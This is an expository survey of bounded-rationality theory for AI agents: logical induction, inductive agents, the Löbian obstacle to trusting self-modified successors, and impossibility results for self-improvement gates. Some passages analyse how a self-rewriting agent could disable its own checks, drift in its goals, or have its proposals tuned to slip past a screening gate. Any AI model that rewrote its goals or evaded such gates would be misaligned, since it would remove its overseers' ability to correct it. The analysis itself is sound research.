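Suppose a bookmaker charges 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Nobody knows how to compute a digit that far out. As far as anyone can tell, the ten digits turn up equally often in π, so a sensible person gives each a probability of 1/10, values the ticket at 10 pence and refuses to pay 30.

The axioms do not allow this. The definition of π fixes the digit, so "the digit is a 7" is either a mathematical truth or a contradiction. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*, the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies "the digit is a 7", in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true while the second is false. The agent must therefore be as sure that the digit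 is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must give the statement a probability of 0.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage, who had done much to build the theory, observed that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could obey it only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) begins with Savage's example. Hacking proposes holding agents to the laws of probability only as far as their knowledge of logic goes. Until an agent knows that one statement implies another, its probabilities need not reflect the implication.

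The usual argument for the stricter rule is that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money, like the one that gave each of two horses a 60 per cent chance. An agent is also certain to lose if it sells the π ticket for 10 pence to someone who has computed the digit and found a 7. But the first agent can find its mistake by adding two numbers, while the ticket seller can avoid its loss only by knowing as much mathematics as the buyer.

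Hacking's rule rightly excuses the second agent, but it also excuses an agent that gives 7 a 91 per cent probability and every other digit 1 per cent. These probabilities add up to 100 per cent and contradict nothing the agent knows. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

Bounded optimality has a similar gap. The digit is the same in every environment, so the best program for this single bet is "always buy" if the digit is a 7 and "always refuse" otherwise. Neither program has to compute anything, and both fit on any machine. But a designer who does not know the digit cannot tell which to install, so she needs a probability that it is a 7. Penalizing computation does not remove the problem either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that Halpern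 and Pass's theory still has the agent model the outputs of unfinished computations with ordinary probabilities, although estimates made in limited time cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability.

### Prices on unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, keep the idea that good beliefs should not lose money, but restrict who may try to win it. They describe a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, which has three parts:

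- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The *market* sets a price from $0 to $1 for each statement every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10 per cent.
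- A *trader* is a strategy that looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

A *world* is a way of labelling statements true or false. On each day, a trader's holdings, counting the cash spent and received, have a value in every world that the proofs published so far do not rule out by simple logic. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if it satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no efficient trader exploits it.

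Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on the tenth day, the trader could have seemed to lose at most $4.50 before then. On the tenth day its holdings are worth $5 more than it paid, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded. Unlimited gains would not count as exploitation if the trader also risked unlimited losses.

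Valuing shares in this way also works for statements that nobody can prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only on proof would measure whether a statement is provable. If neither a statement nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would end up worthless. In a logical inductor, their prices must come to add up to $1. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof shows which. A trader who buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

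Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices for any deductive process. The program combines the traders into a single large one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. This works only if traders' orders change gradually as prices change. For example, suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If its orders must change gradually, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

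### What a logical inductor learns

The proofs of the main results show how a trader could profit if the results were false. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The price must therefore settle. By similar reasoning, the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

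The prices can also become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program to the end proves it for a single input, but this takes longer as the inputs grow. If the market kept pricing the statement about input n at 80 cents on day n, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof is a million days away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

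The same reasoning gives the probability of 1/10 that the axioms rule out. Let the nth statement be that a certain digit of π is a 7, and let the positions of these digits grow so fast that no efficient trader can compute a digit by the day it is needed. If the market kept pricing these shares at 30 cents, a trader could sell them one at a time and gain an average of 20 cents on each. If it kept pricing them at 5 cents, a trader could buy them and gain an average of 5 cents. As long as no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are more or less likely to be 7s, the price on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each share's price later moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process reaches its digit. The agent that gave 7 a probability of 91 per cent would fail this test if it did so regularly.

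Logical inductors also learn to expect their later probabilities to be more accurate than their present ones, although a system that relies on formal proof cannot have strong forms of this self-trust.

### No guarantee by any given day

All these results concern what happens eventually. A trader can gain only a limited amount from mistakes on finitely many days, so changing a logical inductor's prices on those days leaves it a logical inductor. It could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for its first billion days and still satisfy the criterion.

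There is also no set time by which a reasoner must be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every statement in a group is true if a particular distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50 per cent. After a large group of true statements, most of the statements it has given 50 per cent will have been true, and after the next large group of false ones, most will have been false. Its record may look terrible most of the time even though it could not have made better predictions.

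The authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources and spreads its effort over all statements, whether or not a decision depends on them.

No computable method can be consistent in the limit and also eventually become certain of every true but unprovable generalisation by checking more and more cases. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but no proof of this exists, a logical inductor's price for the claim, as for any unprovable truth, will stay below $1 however many cases it checks.

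### From belief to choice

Using a logical inductor's prices as the probabilities in an expected utility calculation fails because the agent has to estimate what would happen if it took actions that it does not take. If it wrongly expects a bad result from an option, it may never try that option and discover the mistake, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The agent could avoid this by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on a source of randomness.

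They judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. In each round t the agent faces a set of options, chooses one, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and then receives a reward rₜ from 0 to 1. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. The list might contain every rule that a program can compute within a certain time. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

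1. *It does not overestimate.* The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds eventually stays below any positive margin, however small.
2. *It covers every hypothesis.* One way is for the hypothesis to promise more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds. Otherwise, the agent must test the hypothesis again and again by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's *record*, which is the sum of rewards minus promises over the tests, must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

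Suppose, in a small example adapted from theirs, that in every round the agent can take a sure payment or bet on a binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. In round t the digit is at position 2ᵗ, which soon becomes too distant to compute. The sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.4.

| Policy | Average when the sure payment is 0.6 | Average when it is 0.4 | Overall |
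|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure payment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Always bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Bet only when the sure payment is 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The first condition alone does not restrict what the agent chooses, since an agent that always bets can estimate 0.5 and be right on average. The restriction comes from the second condition. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always 0, so the agent has no grounds to reject it and must, from some round on, estimate at least as much as the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent's tests do not happen to favour rounds in which the digit is 0, its record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent must also estimate at least 0.49. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

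The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.6 and 0.5 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.55. Because the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn 0.55 on average. Unless it can predict the digits, it can do this only by following the third policy in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If a hypothesis predicted a reward of 0.9 for the bet, the actual reward would fall short by an average of 0.4 per test. The agent can ignore that hypothesis most of the time but has to keep testing it occasionally.

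Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty and receives a small allowance each round. Its bid is the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward runs out of money and cannot win again until it has received more allowances.

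The agent has to consider only the present round's reward, so the theory does not rule out a test that earns little and also ruins every later round, for example by breaking a robot's arm. The agent might still satisfy both conditions with the poor options that remain.

### Agents that predict each other

Logical omniscience causes a further problem when the environment contains a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose a safe option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and a risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it was going to choose. If it knew it would choose the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1, so it would choose the risky one. If it knew it would choose the risky option, that option would be worth 0, so it would choose the safe one.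 Both cases contradict what the agent knew, so no deterministic agent can be logically omniscient and choose the best option here. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the safe option, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always accurate. For the same reason, the agent learns to get at least as much reward as any easily identified option guarantees, which protects it in the long run against schemes like the money pump.

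A rival approach is to judge agents by *regret*, the difference between what they earned and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues object with another prediction problem, in which the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes the first option. The first option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second earns 0.25 and has no regret. An agent that minimises regret therefore gives up two-thirds of its possible earnings. Decision theorists disagree about such cases because the second option never pays less than the first once the prediction is fixed.

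The theory allows many outcomes when two of these agents play a game against each other. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time in this game, even though each cares only about the present round. The agents can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives both more than 0.2.

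The proof uses two agents that are unusually well matched. A hypothesis may recommend defecting and promise a payoff of 0.9, but the agent tests it only in the rare rounds when the other agent also defects. Each test earns 0.2 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.7, so the agent may reject it forever. In an ordinary round, against a cooperating opponent, it would have earned 1. The second condition requires the agent to have evidence against the hypotheses it rejects, but that evidence need not come from typical rounds. This seems too lenient as a standard of rational choice, even if cooperation is a welcome result.

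### A standard or another ideal

The case for treating the two criteria as real standards for limited agents is that programs can meet them, whereas no program can be logically omniscient. The criteria also rule out recognisable faults, such as pricing shares in distant digits at 30 cents for ever or continuing to believe a hypothesis whose promised results repeatedly fail to occur.

Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory can go further and tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on whatever problem it meets, or what odds to offer on an unproved conjecture. They point out that their approach, unlike bounded optimality, includes a general recipe for building an agent. However, the resulting agent behaves well only in the limit.

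That limitation is the main reason to call these criteria new ideals. An agent that makes a million decisions and is then switched off has neither met nor violated them, whatever it did. A logical inductor also needs ever more computing power as the days pass, which no fixed machine can supply. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* criticized the theory of logical induction for giving no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner could achieve and no useful estimate of how much computation a task would need.

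The 2023 theory answers a small part of this complaint by settling how much more computing time an agent needs than the hypotheses it considers. Suppose the agent considers every hypothesis computable within a certain time and needs no more time itself. One of those hypotheses could then run the agent's own program, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the hypothesis. To meet the criterion, the agent must therefore use more time than the hypotheses, but the auction shows that the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. Unlike a bounded-optimal program, these agents can be judged only against the advice of rules a little simpler than themselves.

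The proof also shows roughly how fast the average overestimate shrinks. One suggested allowance for hypothesis i is 1/(n·i²) in each round n greater than i. The total overestimate cannot exceed the total of the allowances, so after a million rounds the average overestimate is below 0.00003, which is a useful guarantee for an agent with a finite life.

Coverage takes far longer. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always yields a reward of 0.5, and the tenth recommends one that always yields 1. If the first keeps winning with bids of 0.5, the tenth has to accumulate more than 0.5 in allowances to outbid it, which takes about 5 × 10^22 rounds. At a thousand decisions a second, the agent would need more than a hundred times the present age of the universe to try the better option once.

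Larger allowances would shorten the wait for the tenth hypothesis, but the total paid out by any given round is finite, so only finitely many hypotheses would have enough to bid 0.5 by then. A designer can put the most promising hypotheses first, but the agent's lifetime performance then depends heavily on that order, much as AIXI's behaviour depends on its reference machine.

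## What an agent can prove about its own successor

An agent that makes a poor choice can usually choose differently next time, but one that rewrites itself badly may not get another chance, because the rewrite can remove whatever would have detected the mistake. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine guards against this by changing its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, so whether it can improve itself depends on which proofs it can find.

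Schmidhuber notes that the machine must ignore some improvements, including those that cannot be proved from its axioms. Suppose a fast search routine finishes on every input only if a claim about whole numbers is true, and that claim can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. The machine will then keep its slow routine forever, even if the claim is true. Schmidhuber adds that there are "pathological" environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any change worthwhile.

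Other improvements have proofs that the machine cannot find within its time and memory. Finding a proof technique that is 60 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps may take the searcher 2 × 10^21 steps, or about 75,000 years at a billion steps a second.

These limits prevent the machine from making some improvements but not others. A different difficulty affects the changes that matter most for self-improvement, those that produce a successor that will keep reasoning and changing itself.

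### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

If a chess program could predict every move its successor would make, it could play those moves itself without the successor. A successor is worth building because it will work out things its predecessor has not. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call the problem of trusting such a successor *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who said it is hard to write characters cleverer than their author.

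*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes from earlier work the principle that an account of trust must allow for an agent not knowing what its successor will decide. The agent has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions. Similarly, people who buy a calculator don't know the answers to the sums they will enter, but they know that it adds correctly.

If an agent acts only on proof, the obvious general fact about its successor is that it will also act only on proof. The chess program might reason that the new version will make a move only after proving that the move does not lose. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the program from concluding from this that the new version will not make a losing move, although the inference seems sound.

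### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and let P be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. So unless T proves P, a reasoner using T cannot prove that P would be true if T proved it.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add to T the axiom that P is false, the enlarged system can conclude that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" cannot create a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T already proves P.

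A consistent T therefore cannot even prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". A person who believes the axioms of arithmetic will accept that statement, but it does not follow from the axioms.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, apply this to an agent that is considering a successor much like itself. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves such successors, with goals similar to its own, because the pattern then repeats like tiles on a floor. The chess program's reasoning about its successor runs as follows:

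1. The present program may install the successor only if T proves that the successor will not make a losing move.
2. The successor will make a move only if T proves that the move does not lose.
3. So whatever move the successor makes, T proves that it does not lose.
4. So whatever move the successor makes, it does not lose.

The program can establish the third statement by reading the successor's code. To reach the fourth, it must establish, for each possible move, that if T proves the move safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for moves that T already proves safe. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, means that the program would have to check the moves one by one, which is the work it was supposed to hand over to its successor.

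*Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this work, describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true. The obstacle rules out that proof when the two agents use the same axioms. It also affects an agent that leaves its code alone, because its later self will use those axioms too. Oddly, the agent will make any move it has proved safe, yet it cannot approve in advance of a later version doing the same.

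An agent that changes itself only when it can prove the change safe is blocked from creating a successor that follows the same rule. This is the Löbian obstacle, which is easy to confuse with the existence of safe changes that have no proof. In *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, an online exchange, a critic of this research proposes requiring a proof of safety for every change. He accepts that this excludes some safe changes but does not find the restriction severe. The reply is that the research starts from this strategy, and that the problem is the blocked successor rather than the excluded changes.

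A Gödel machine faces the obstacle when a rewrite keeps a proof searcher with the same axioms. The value of switching depends partly on the changes the new searcher later adopts, and the machine cannot generally infer that those changes will be good from the fact that the searcher will have proved them good. It may still be able to justify particular rewrites whose effects it can work out directly. Limiting proof length does not by itself remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed.

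### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. If Tₙ₊₁ consists of Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true, an agent using Tₙ₊₁ can trust a successor that uses Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can therefore approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈, and so on for a hundred generations. This method is poorly suited to an agent that is supposed to keep improving, because each generation can prove less than the one before and the last cannot approve any successor of this kind.

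Another method, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same axioms. These axioms include a number κ but do not give its value. If a successor proves a claim about κ, the agent may infer the same claim about κ − 1, provided that κ is above 0. Suppose each agent has to prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. The successor will prove this about the κ steps after it takes over, so the agent can infer that at least κ − 1 of them are safe. Adding the agent's own step gives the required κ safe steps. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because the agent cannot prove that κ is above 0.

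The method suits goals that divide into steps, such as avoiding a disaster, better than goals that consist of a single result, such as winning a tournament. If the last agent proves that it will win, the one before can infer this only if κ is above 0, the one before that only if κ is above 1, and so on back to the first. In *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a discussion of such methods, one participant suspects that the chain of successors is effectively finite, because some agent will discover that κ is too small. Another replies that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always approve a successor like itself.

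The same participant distinguishes satisficers and maximisers from *meliorizers*, which look for an improvement on some fallback policy. Researchers first found ways for satisficers to approve successors like themselves, and then for meliorizers. He considers the maximiser's aim untenable and expects researchers will eventually want something between a meliorizer and a maximiser. A Gödel machine is a meliorizer because it compares each rewrite with carrying on unchanged.

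Replacing proof with probabilistic reasoning is a more radical change. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

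Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. If success depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. They find this unsatisfying because the agent leaves nothing for its later self to decide, and because no powerful agent could feasibly do the whole calculation at once.

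An agent that makes each choice as it arises can have a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects each time that its other press will be red, it will press red both times and get $5. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it always presses green.

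Demski and colleagues exclude such traps by assumption and then prove that the agent has no reason to prefer rewriting itself, even though it cannot predict its later actions. But they allow each rewrite to change only one response, and they assume that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, but a limited agent usually has to find the move first.

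They hope that a version of logical induction, which treats prices on unproved statements as probabilities, can provide a more realistic assumption. This is still a conjecture, and they expect even the improved results to be "woefully unrealistic". They also suspect that agents that learn will always face some limit on rewriting themselves, because an agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences.

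### No test accepts exactly the improvements

An agent need not rely on proof to screen its changes. It could run a set of tests or have another program review each one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examine what any automatic screening procedure, or *gate*, can guarantee. Their gate is a program that takes the present agent p and a candidate q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the replacement of p by q. They want it to have two properties:

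- *Soundness*: it accepts a candidate only if the candidate's true score is higher than the present agent's.
- *Completeness*: it accepts every candidate whose true score is higher.

For the proof, they use a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, when run on the input 0, it eventually halts and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now write a candidate q that works as follows:

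1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

A program can refer to its own text in this way, just as a Gödel machine can contain a complete description of itself. The gate always halts, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a candidate no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so it has rejected a real improvement. Therefore, no gate can be both sound and complete.

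The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. It also holds for several other kinds of gate, such as one that may toss coins but must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. If such a gate tosses ten coins, another program could go through all 1,024 possible runs and adopt the majority verdict. That program would be a gate that is always right, which the theorem rules out.

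Hiding the gate's code from whoever writes the candidates makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but that candidate still exists, and the writer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The code is even harder to hide when an agent writes its own changes and contains the gate. The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

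Moser and colleagues show that no search program can reliably find even one improvement, which might seem easier than judging every candidate correctly. This holds even if the program can read the code of the generator that proposes candidates. Suppose the generator proposes q first and only copies of p after that, and q outputs 0 if the search program selects it and 1 otherwise. If the program selects q, q is no improvement. If it does not, q is an improvement, but the program has either returned nothing or chosen a copy of p.

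Moser and colleagues state that "the proof ingredients are classical". The result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Moser and colleagues count as their contribution the model of self-improvement and the results that follow from it about search and repeated updates.

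A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. The Gödel machine is a more useful gate, and it is sound if its axioms are true. A program can list every improvement provable from given axioms by generating all the proofs in turn. But for the simple score above, no program can list all the real improvements, because some depend on the present agent never halting. A proof-based gate therefore misses infinitely many real improvements.

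### What bounded testing recovers

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by using a less ambitious measure. They fix a time limit of T steps for running each candidate, a similar limit for generating it, and a maximum number of candidates. A program's *bounded score* is 1 if it halts within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A search program can run every candidate up to the limit and return the first with a higher bounded score than the present agent. With 100 candidates, and a limit of a million steps to generate each one and another million to run it, the search takes about 200 million steps.

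The self-referring candidate is harmless here. It has to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it misses the time limit and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, provided the gate can calculate them in advance.

The result extends to agents that interact with an environment, but only if there are finitely many actions and observations, all probabilities and rewards are rational numbers that a program can compute, and the agent has limited computation per step. The search must then consider every possible sequence of events, and with two possible observations per step, there are about 10^15 sequences over 50 steps.

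Guarantees about an agent's bounded score do not necessarily hold for its true score. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its bounded score is the number it gets right within the time limit. The original version gets all ten right, but too slowly. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task and gives up on another slow one, so the bounded score rises by one while the true score falls by one.

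| Version | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts every update, even though each one lowers the true score. This happens without anyone trying to deceive the gate and without any program referring to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is still an open question how fast the two scores can diverge if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these larger tests.

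Whether the final version is worse depends on what the time limit represents. If it only saves the tester's time, the updates have halved the agent's ability. If answers are useless after the deadline, as in tournament chess, the original version was worthless and every update was an improvement. The example's true score gives full credit for an answer however late it comes, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Russell and Subramanian would credit a late answer only with the value it still had.

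The impossibility theorem likewise depends on programs that may run for ever, whereas a real machine has a finite memory and a finite life. In principle, a gate could determine how such a machine would behave by simulating it to the end. But if the successor will run for a year, simulating one possible course of its life on the same hardware takes about a year. The remaining problem is the amount of computation, since the agent would usually have to decide with far less than its successor will use.

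### When passing tests is enough

An agent that only wants to know whether a faster program gives the same answers as its present one still needs to know when it has tested enough. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies this problem through an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and wants to know when it no longer needs the teacher.

In his example, the rule depends on the last three binary digits of a number. The teacher has secretly chosen some of the three positions and answers 1 if an odd number of the digits there are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The agent tries 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both a rule that uses the last two digits and a rule that uses only the first. The third question didn't help, because its answer followed from the first two. If the agent had asked about 1 (001)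 instead of 6, only one of the eight possible rules would have remained, and it could have answered every future question correctly.

The agent can be certain here because it knows in advance what kinds of rule are possible. Lu proves that no program can always supply equivalent knowledge from the code alone. Such a program would have to take any two programs that always halt and produce a finite list of inputs such that if the two agree on the list, they agree everywhere. Suppose one program always outputs 0, and the other, on input t, outputs 1 if some third program has halted within t steps and 0 otherwise. If the third program ever halts, the list must include an input on which the first two differ. Running them on the list would therefore show whether the third program halts, and no method can do that for every program.

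This limits what an agent can establish about an arbitrary program by testing alone. But an agent that writes its own successor can choose one whose structure it understands. For example, it might replace a subroutine with a faster one that someone has already proved equivalent.

Lu also proves that self-revision cannot enable an agent to decide problems that it could not in principle have decided from the start with the same outside sources of information. A single program can simulate all the revisions, including changes to the part that makes the revisions, so it can decide whatever the revised agent decides. He stresses that this does not limit practical improvement. For instance, an agent might store answers to more and more questions and keep getting faster at answering them indefinitely.

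### Probable improvement

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems concern the worst case and do not show that self-improvement cannot occur. Even their result about coin-tossing gates requires a low chance of error on every possible pair of programs. An agent might settle for being right about most of the changes it is likely to consider, and neither the theorems nor the Löbian obstacle rules that out.

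Lu compares the two standards in an experiment with learned rules like the one above. In one condition, 99 per cent of the inputs came from a restricted set and 1 per cent from the full range. A stopping rule that dismissed the teacher once fresh tests indicated an error rate of at most 2 per cent did so in 91 per cent of 600 trials. The average error rate after dismissal was about 0.3 per cent, and no trial exceeded 2 per cent. A stopping rule that waited passively for enough examples to be certain of every answer dismissed the teacher in only 5 per cent of trials, because the rare inputs it needed seldom appeared.

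Looser evidence was much less reliable. When 10 per cent of the inputs came from the full range, a rule that stopped once the agent's predictions seemed stable left an error rate above 2 per cent in 193 of 600 trials. Even the careful tests support a guarantee only for inputs drawn the same way as in testing, and a successor may meet different inputs, partly because it acts differently.

The agent's task is harder when improvements are rare. Suppose only one in a thousand proposed changes is a real improvement, and a gate accepts all the real ones and 1 per cent of the others. Out of a thousand proposals, it will accept one good change and about ten bad ones. Although the gate is right 99 per cent of the time, a change it accepts is probably not an improvement. The proportion of bad changes among those accepted would be even higher if the proposer had learned which bad changes the gate tends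 to accept.

Mistakes also accumulate, which is the main argument for demanding proof. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent's goals, the agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping them through a thousand rewrites. That chance falls to 37 per cent over a million rewrites and to practically zero over a billion. To keep a 99 per cent chance over a billion rewrites, the agent would need an error rate of about one in a hundred billion, a rate too low for ordinary testing to establish.

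This calculation assumes that the agent cannot undo its mistakes. If a faster subroutine turns out to give wrong answers, an agent that has kept the old one can restore it, so a modest number of tests may be enough to justify trying the change. A mistake in the agent's goals may be harder to reverse, because a successor that judges the change by its new goals may see no reason to undo it. A change to the gate may also be hard to reverse, since any proposal to restore the old gate must pass the altered one.

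## Self-modification without proof

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself if it always chooses optimally, foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that falls slightly short of these conditions loses only slightly under three kinds of imperfection, but can lose much more under a fourth.

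### A small tolerance that grows

They compare four kinds of limited agent:

- An *ε-optimiser* may take an action whose expected utility is below the best available, by at most ε.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by at most ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent gives its next percept probabilities that are wrong by at most ε.
- An *ε-impatient* agent discounts future utility more steeply than it should.

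Misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents still choose perfectly given what they want and believe. They turn down any change that looks worse to them, so the harm from their mistake doesn't grow as they rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 at each step, and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, for a total of at most 10. If its utility function is wrong by 0.01 at each step, then from any step onward it gets at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 less than the best total it could still get.

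The ε-optimiser can do far worse. If it tolerates a loss of 0.1 out of 10, it could adopt a successor that takes good actions, worth 1 each, up to step 44 and worthless actions from then on. Discounted to the present, the loss is 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, so the agent accepts it. As the bad steps get closer, they are discounted less.

| Step | Good steps left | Loss from then on (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
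| 1 | 44 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 33 | 0.31 |
| 23 | 22 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 11 | 3.14 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that had the same tolerance but could not rewrite itself would abandon this plan at step 2, when the loss reaches 0.108. The self-modifying agent applies its standard only when it picks the successor. The successor then makes the choices and need not apply the same standard. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the expected loss after t steps can be as high as min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)), and Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come within a factor γ of this limit. Steeper discounting makes the decline faster.

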